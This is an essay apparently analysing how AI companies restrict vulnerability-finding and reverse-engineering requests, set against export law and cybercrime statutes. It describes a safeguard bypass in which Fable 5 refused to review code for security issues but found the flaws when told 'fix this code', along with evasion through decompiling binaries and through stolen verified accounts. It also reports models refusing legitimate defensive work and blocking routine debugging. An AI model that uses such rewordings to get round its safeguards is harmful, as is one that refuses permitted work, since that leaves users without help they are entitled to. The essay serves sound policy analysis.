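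The editing definition seems to exclude decompiler output until someone edits it. Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reports that the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for Slack, Apple's Finder and a backdoor belonging to the espionage group Turla from the shipped binaries and vendors' documents. An engineer maintaining a program whose source has been lost is in a similar position. He can edit only the recovered code, so that is the form he prefers.

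Artifact rules have a different weakness when applied to smart contracts. A strict rule would allow a search of a contract's source but block a search of its bytecode, even if the developer has published the source. In that case, searching the bytecode reveals nothing that searching the source couldn't, and the argument that people with binaries lack the source doesn't apply. If the developer hasn't published the source, a customer deciding whether to trust the contract with money can check only the bytecode.

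### What the published rules leave open

Anthropic's help page doesn't define source code. The system card for Opus 5 contrasts it with compiled binaries, which settles the ordinary cases but not most of those in the table. Bytecode is probably forbidden because it comes out of a compiler, while minified JavaScript is probably permitted because it doesn't. Decompiler output could be permitted because it is text in a source language, or forbidden because it came from a compiled binary.

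Published source has not always been enough either. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, Protos' *Anthropic’s new model refuses to find smart contract vulnerabilities* quoted a chief executive who complained that the model "won't even look at my repo". The exception for source code that Anthropic made in July seems to cover a developer's own contract, but the question about bytecode remains open.

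KIberblick reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially bans reverse engineering, and that the blocks come from classifiers that react to binary analysis. If a flagged request switches a Claude Code session from Fable or Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, the session stays on the older model. One misjudged file can therefore lower the quality of the work that follows, and users of borderline forms can't estimate beforehand by how much.

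OpenAI's safeguards don't seem to depend on a file's form. In the public test of GPT-6 Astra on SRE-Bench, none of the 64 games or six firmware images produced a graded run, but at least 53 of the 64 imitation malware samples did. All three kinds of file were binaries, so form can't explain the difference. The model has to trigger hidden behaviour in the game tasks and take control of a device in the firmware tasks, which may sound more like an attack than analysing malware does. OpenAI warned at Astra's launch that its extra checks can stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

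### Following origin or function

A rule can classify a file by its origin instead of its form. Under such a rule, C code produced by a decompiler would be treated the same as the binary it was made from. Export law has used origin to loosen restrictions since October 2000, when the government extended its lenient treatment of public source code to free binaries compiled from it. Exporters had to know only which source a binary came from, and those who had compiled it themselves already knew.

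An AI company usually doesn't know where a file came from, because files seldom carry reliable proof of their history. The company has to infer the origin from the text and the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's classifiers already assess the conversation as well as the file, so they could take origin into account, but they could also infer it wrongly, a risk that checking only the file type avoids.

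We can use the earlier numbers to estimate roughly how many honest users this might block. Of the million requests, 300 attackers and 19,980 honest users had converted a binary. Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of converted files and mistakes 1% of ordinary source code for converted code. It would stop 270 of those attackers, 17,982 of the honest converters and 8,991 developers who had submitted genuine source. That is about 100 innocent requests for each malicious one, better than the 167 for the original block on binaries. The improvement depends on the invented conversion rates, which assume that attackers convert more often than honest people. If half of the honest users converted too, the ratio would be about 200.

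The 8,991 developers would have a grievance because they submitted exactly what a published permission described and were still blocked for code that resembled a decompiler's output. Some would be programmers who write terse code, and others would be maintaining old software that someone had recovered from a binary years earlier. An artifact rule also makes mistakes, but a user can predict them by looking at the file.

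A function rule depends on what the material lets a person do. The American regulation on gun files is an example, since its test is whether a file is ready for a machine to use. For software, a company could restrict searches of any program whose maker hasn't published the source, whatever form the user submits, including assembly, bytecode and decompiler output. The restriction wouldn't apply to the bytecode of a smart contract with published source, or to the firmware of a router whose maker had released the code.

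To apply a rule that depends on public source code, someone has to check that the source is public and matches the file. That is easy for a well-documented smart contract and difficult for a firewall that combines open-source libraries with private code. A function rule can also restrict work well beyond its target. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* reports that those restrictions also affect legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting. Cloning a game and fixing one both involve working out how it behaves, so a classifier for that activity will often detect it in both.

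Rules about function also need regular revision, because what a file lets someone do depends on the tools available. LLM4Decompile, published in 2024, recovered working code from raw assembly for only 5% of the samples that Kohli and colleagues gave it. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra could usually work out in about 18 minutes what a program of about 17,000 lines did. A company that restricted material according to its usefulness would have had to change its rules several times over that period, and users could not have relied on a policy they had read about six months earlier.

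## Rules based on the person, the purpose or the act

An artifact rule that blocks many honest people may still be the best rule available if the alternatives block more of them or stop fewer attackers. Rules based on the person, the purpose or the act can be judged the same way as artifact rules, by whether they are stricter where the risk is higher and how easily people can get around them.

### Hacking tools and criminal purpose

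Members of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that the United States has joined, agree to punish people who deal in hacking tools. Article 6 covers anyone who makes, sells, obtains or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for breaking into computers, intercepting data, or damaging data or systems, but only if they intend it to be used for one of those crimes. The article's second paragraph exempts people who have such a tool for another reason, such as "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

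So the article has two purpose tests, one for the tool and one for the person. According to the treaty's explanatory report, if the drafters had covered only tools designed exclusively for crime, prosecutors could hardly ever have proved a case. If they had covered every tool that could serve a crime, guilt would have depended entirely on the defendant's state of mind. They settled on "primarily", which they expected to exclude most dual-use tools. Ghidra would fall outside the article on that ground alone. An exploit written for a penetration test might meet the test for tools, but its author would lack the criminal intent.

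Germany added section 202c to its Criminal Code in August 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing computer programs "whose purpose" is to commit such an offence. The German text omits the word "primarily", which the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime uses, and has no express exception for testing. Because a program has no purpose of its own, readers had to guess whose purpose counted. The lead developer of KisMAC, a free tool for finding wireless networks, gave up the project that summer and blamed the new law.

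The head of a security testing company, a professor and a Linux user challenged the section in the Federal Constitutional Court. On 18 May 2009 the Court dismissed their complaints because none of them ran a real risk of prosecution. To explain why, it had to interpret the section. It held that the section covers a program only if its author wrote or modified it to be used for these crimes, and only if that intention shows outwardly, for instance in how the author advertises it. A program that is merely suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, isn't covered. The real malware that the testing company collected for its work could well fall under the section, but the company didn't intend to prepare a crime with it.

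This sensible reading draws the line about where most people would want it. But it came 21 months after the law took effect, too late to help KisMAC.

### Intent before and after the event

A prosecutor in a section 202c case can examine the defendant's advertisements, messages and payments, and find out what buyers did with the tool. The defendant can respond to the evidence, and witnesses who lie risk punishment. The purpose conditions in American copyright law rely on the same kind of inquiry. A model facing one request cannot conduct such an inquiry, so an attacker who falsely claims to maintain 200 routers for a living risks no punishment for the lie.

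Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level of its Cyber Verification Program. There is no reason to permit such requests, but the rule only stops people who disclose their intent.

Intent is easier to infer from a month of requests than from a single one. An account that searches one router's firmware for flaws for a week and then asks for help with a patch looks different from one that moves on to a stranger's network. A company can make that comparison only if it keeps records. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that Anthropic has required customers to let it retain their Fable data for 30 days so that it can research and respond to jailbreaks. Retention lets a company apply a purpose rule after the event, roughly as a court does. The company can then close an attacker's account, but the attacker already has the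 list of flaws.

Authorisation is easier to handle than intent because a tester can write it down. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a security model, released on 5 November 2026, that the company trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". A model can check a target against a list of permitted systems but can't tell whether the person who wrote the list owns them, so the training protects better against a model that exceeds its scope than against a dishonest user.

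### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore put much of their effort into finding out who the user is. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited arrangement for organisations. In April it announced that it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Customers in the highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, which could reverse-engineer binaries and search them for vulnerabilities. Three months later, Anthropic barred unverified users of Opus 5 from using it to search binaries for vulnerabilities.

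By May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), verified users no longer needed a special model to work on binaries and could use the ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5-Cyber to a smaller group for penetration testing and similar work. It didn't expect this model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, because the training had mainly made it more permissive.

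OpenAI illustrated the difference with a published flaw in React Server Components, a popular tool for building websites. A user asks for a working exploit to confirm that the flaw has been repaired. With the default safeguards, GPT-5.5 declines and offers substitutes such as a script that checks version numbers. For a verified user, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. If the verified user asks to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the attack and tests it on a practice server.

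Trusted Access is a set of rules based on the act, which loosen as OpenAI learns more about the user. Even for verified users, the safeguards still block credential theft, the deployment of malware and attacks on third parties' systems.

In May, OpenAI expected to broaden access as its verification improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August the company added Blue and Red tiers to Daybreak, its wider security project. But OpenAI still limits early access to its strongest models. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went at first to a small number of approved customers.

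### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic replaced its single level of verified access with three tiers on 6 October 2026. By early December its conditions were these:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, validating vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
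| Who can apply | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Also a record of security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but reviews are running late | None |

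An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as a recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw. A small firm without one must have been in business for a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic wants evidence it can check independently, so a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Anthropic reviews every Specialized applicant together with the US government, and members of Project Glasswing move into that tier, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

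The engineer with the 200 routers should qualify for Defense Access, because the routers are her employer's infrastructure and she wants to confirm which flaws are real. A consultancy that looked after a client's routers would wait about another week for its separate approval. The published description of Defense Access doesn't expressly mention searching binaries for new flaws, though it would be strange to let her validate a flaw in firmware but not look for one. OpenAI's policy is clearer on this point because it mentions binary reverse engineering.

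For a professional, the process can be quick. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a German administrator describes how Opus 5.5's classifiers stopped a Claude Code session on 26 September and handed it to Opus 4.8. He went through the application to the older, single-level programme the same day. He also notes that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so something the user never saw can trigger a block. This is one case, and he had security work to describe. A hobbyist may not think access is worth a passport scan.

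### Who stays outside

People on Anthropic's free plan can't apply. Organisations that won't let Anthropic retain their data need an exemption. Anthropic also considers whether an applicant's main business is defence, whether a government could compel the applicant to hand over access, and whether the applicant mostly serves military, intelligence or police customers.

These criteria are also proxies. A hospital in a country with an intrusive government may have the same vulnerable pumps as a hospital in Denmark, and a greater need for help. Anthropic can't easily tell whether officials would use the hospital's account, so it may deny the hospital access because of its location. That decision is defensible for a model that writes exploits, but it may leave the hospital without help it needs.

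Identity rules also give the company a lot of power over its customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and that more than 200 companies and governments could use it by June. Lobbying favours organisations that can afford it. The conditions published in October are an improvement, but Anthropic still reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees violations of its policies.

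### Stolen and misused accounts

Verification establishes who applied for access, but someone else may be using the account. A thief who takes over a penetration tester's account gets the tester's permissions, and each extra permission gives thieves more reason to steal the account.

Since 1 June, OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to use Advanced Account Security, a set of protections against account takeover. Organisations can instead confirm that their staff use a phishing-resistant login method, such as a physical security key. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys, the codes that let a program log in, every seven days, and will stop accepting API keys from them on 15 December. The higher tiers also require background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Much of this depends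 on the applicant's word, because Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have the controls.

On Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, but the verification covers only the organisation and the person who applies. A bookkeeper therefore has the same permissions as the head of security, and a dishonest employee has access without needing to steal it. Organisations on the larger plans can reduce this risk by assigning access by role, and the caps on users in the higher tiers also reduce it.

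An attacker who decompiles a binary can keep using the readable code, but a stolen verified account works only until its owner or the company notices. The attacker may then need to steal another account for the next search. Anthropic's programme requires human review of automated safety flags by default.

### "Fix this code"

Fable 5 shows how a rule based on the act can fail. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to block searches for vulnerabilities. Researchers at Amazon gave it code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The model refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when told to "fix this code". Its repairs identified the flaws, because a model can't repair a flaw without finding it.

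On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted by News Times (2026), required a licence to export the models to any "foreign person", wherever located. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

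The government's main concern was that foreign military intelligence might get hold of the models, according to the security news site teiss. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also complained that Anthropic had dismissed the first warnings. Administration officials believed that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to access the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

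Anthropic gave a much less alarming account of what the model had done. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also demonstrated how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but it named the models, so others could repeat the comparison. If Anthropic is right, the prompt got past the rule but gave an attacker nothing that weaker models couldn't provide.

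Katie Moussouris, who founded the security firm Luta Security and serves on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department, read the Amazon paper at Anthropic's request. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic couldn't remove the ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. CyberScoop reported that she was one of dozens of experts who signed an open letter against the controls.

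Her argument is convincing about finding and fixing flaws, which are two stages of one job, but it is weaker against act-based rules in general. A company can let a model repair a flaw but not write a finished exploit, because a developer seldom needs the exploit to make the repair.

The new classifier that blocked the technique also flagged routine coding and debugging more often. Moussouris called this "friendly fire" in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, and pointed out that attackers could switch to other models. Her prediction that most organisations that need help would never qualify for Mythos now looks too pessimistic, since Defense Access has opened Mythos models to individual researchers.

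The government withdrew the controls on 30 June. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Less than four weeks later, Anthropic's exception for source code let any user ask Opus 5 for the kind of review that Fable 5 had refused, so nobody had to distinguish reviewing source code from fixing it any more.

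The June order was an identity rule based on nationality, but its legal basis was partly a purpose rule, as a Harvard Law Review essay explains. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreign nationals. It didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. A company reading the regulations on 11 June could hardly have predicted such an order. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

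Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, scoring jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much work the attacker would still have to do, and how easily other people could discover them. On Anthropic's evidence, "fix this code" would score low on the first criterion. Under such a standard, a government would have to consider how much a forbidden answer would help an attacker before it acted.

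### Intrusion software, from Wassenaar to ACE

Export officials had already spent years on a similar problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control, and each country enforces the controls under its own law. In December 2013 the group added items related to "intrusion software" to its lists, mainly to restrict spyware sales to repressive governments.

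The definition covers software specially designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal execution so that it runs instructions from outside. An exploit for `echo` that overwrites the return address alters execution in this way. The definition excludes debuggers and reverse engineering tools, so it did not restrict exports of Ghidra.

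The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. In export law "technology" includes know-how, so a researcher who emailed a foreign company to explain a new way of exploiting its product might have needed a licence. Moussouris, who later joined the US delegation that renegotiated the text, writes that the language accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

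In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed adding the controls to American law in a stricter form than many other members had adopted. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau also planned to generally refuse licences for products that included or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. Many security companies objected, pointing out that a multinational might need a licence to discuss a flaw with its own engineers abroad while attackers were already exploiting it.

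The government never adopted the proposal and went back to Wassenaar. In December 2017 the members narrowed the software controls and exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the controls on technology. The United States applied the revised controls in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. It also created a standing permission called License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE).

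| What ACE considers | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Item | It covers only listed "cybersecurity items" |
| Destination | It doesn't apply to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea |
| User | Government users in countries of concern generally need a licence. So do private users in the most sensitive countries, including China and Russia, but with exceptions for banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies |
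| Use | Exports to private users for vulnerability disclosure or incident response get wider permission. No export may go ahead under ACE if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a system without its owner's authorisation |

Under ACE, an American company can sell a controlled penetration testing platform to a French bank without applying for a licence, and usually to a private insurer in China. It needs a licence to sell to a Chinese ministry, and normally to a Chinese software firm. If the company has reason to know that the French bank plans to break into a competitor's network, ACE doesn't cover that sale either.

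The condition about use is workable because an exporter normally knows its customer. It has a contract, an address and usually a salesperson who has asked what the product is for, and it risks a penalty if it ignores an obvious warning. An AI company has no comparable knowledge of a stranger who pays by credit card, but its verification programmes provide something close to it.

### Scoring the four kinds of rule

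In this table, "good" always means desirable, so a good score for burden means that a rule hinders few people. The scores are judgements, and some are based on little evidence.

| | Artifact rule | Purpose rule | Identity rule | Act rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | Fair. Zero-days cluster in closed products, but honest outsiders also need to search binaries | Good. Article 6 separates the authorised tester from the criminal with the same tool | Fair. Vetting shows a record of honest work, but a dishonest colleague passes with everyone else | Good for exploits, poor for finding flaws, which defenders also have to do |
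| Ease of checking | Good. Anthropic's classifier treated source code and binaries differently in real traffic | Poor for a single request, much better in court | Fair. Defense Access takes about two days, but reviews for Red Team Access are running late | Fair. Fable 5's classifiers recognised "review" but missed "fix" |
| Cost of evasion | Poor. Ghidra is free, although the converted code loses information | Poor before the event. A false explanation costs nothing | Good. An attacker has to deceive a reviewer, steal an account or corrupt an insider | Fair. A change of wording revealed flaws in Fable 5, but Gray Swan's attacker got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 |
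| Burden on legitimate users | Fair. Developers with source code are free to search, but customers and malware analysts are not | Fair. No paperwork, but section 202c scared off the developer of KisMAC | Fair. Professionals can qualify quickly, while free users and some foreign organisations can't | Poor. Blocking "fix this code" also interrupted routine debugging |
| Predictability | Good for ordinary files, poor for decompiled code and bytecode | Poor until a court explains the rule, which took 21 months in Germany | Fair. Anthropic publishes its conditions but keeps wide discretion | Poor. Users can't tell where a classifier will draw the line |

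Identity rules score well for being hard to evade, but this score is the least certain. It reflects the security requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic impose, and there is no public count of how often attackers get past them. Criminals have long traded stolen logins, and a verified account for a strong cyber model would be valuable.

### An artifact default with exceptions for verified users

An artifact rule works best where an identity rule is slow, but it wrongly blocks some people, whom an identity rule can help. Anthropic combines the two by applying its rule on binaries by default and giving verified professionals wider access.

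The earlier example of a million hypothetical requests can illustrate the benefit of verification. Suppose that verification lets through 70% of the honest requests and 5% of the malicious ones, and that the malicious requests that get through come from stolen or misused accounts.

| Policy | Malicious requests stopped | Honest requests stopped | Honest requests stopped per malicious one |
|---|---|---|---|
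| Block binaries for everyone | 600 | 99,900 | 167 |
| Block binaries, except for verified users | 570 | 29,970 | 53 |
| Require verification for every search | 950 | 299,700 | 315 |

The exception allows 69,930 honest requests that would otherwise be blocked, along with 30 malicious ones. Extending verification to source code would stop another 380 malicious requests but also another 269,730 honest ones, or about 710 honest requests for each malicious one. That could be worthwhile if the average attack is damaging enough. But the assumption that 70% of honest users would verify is probably too high for source code, because a student checking a homework program is less likely than a malware analyst to send Anthropic an ID.

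ACE follows a similar order, starting with the item. Most software isn't on the list of cybersecurity items, so its exporters never reach the special conditions for those items. Only the remaining exporters have to consider who the customer is and what the customer will do, so these harder questions come up in a small number of cases.

A default also lets a company change one part of the policy at a time. If attackers start decompiling binaries in large numbers, Anthropic could require verification for decompiled code without changing the rule for ordinary source code. If a new model is much better at finding flaws in public libraries, Anthropic could require verification for the most widely used ones. Either change would bring more applicants, and Anthropic is already behind with reviews for Red Team Access, which only organisations can request.
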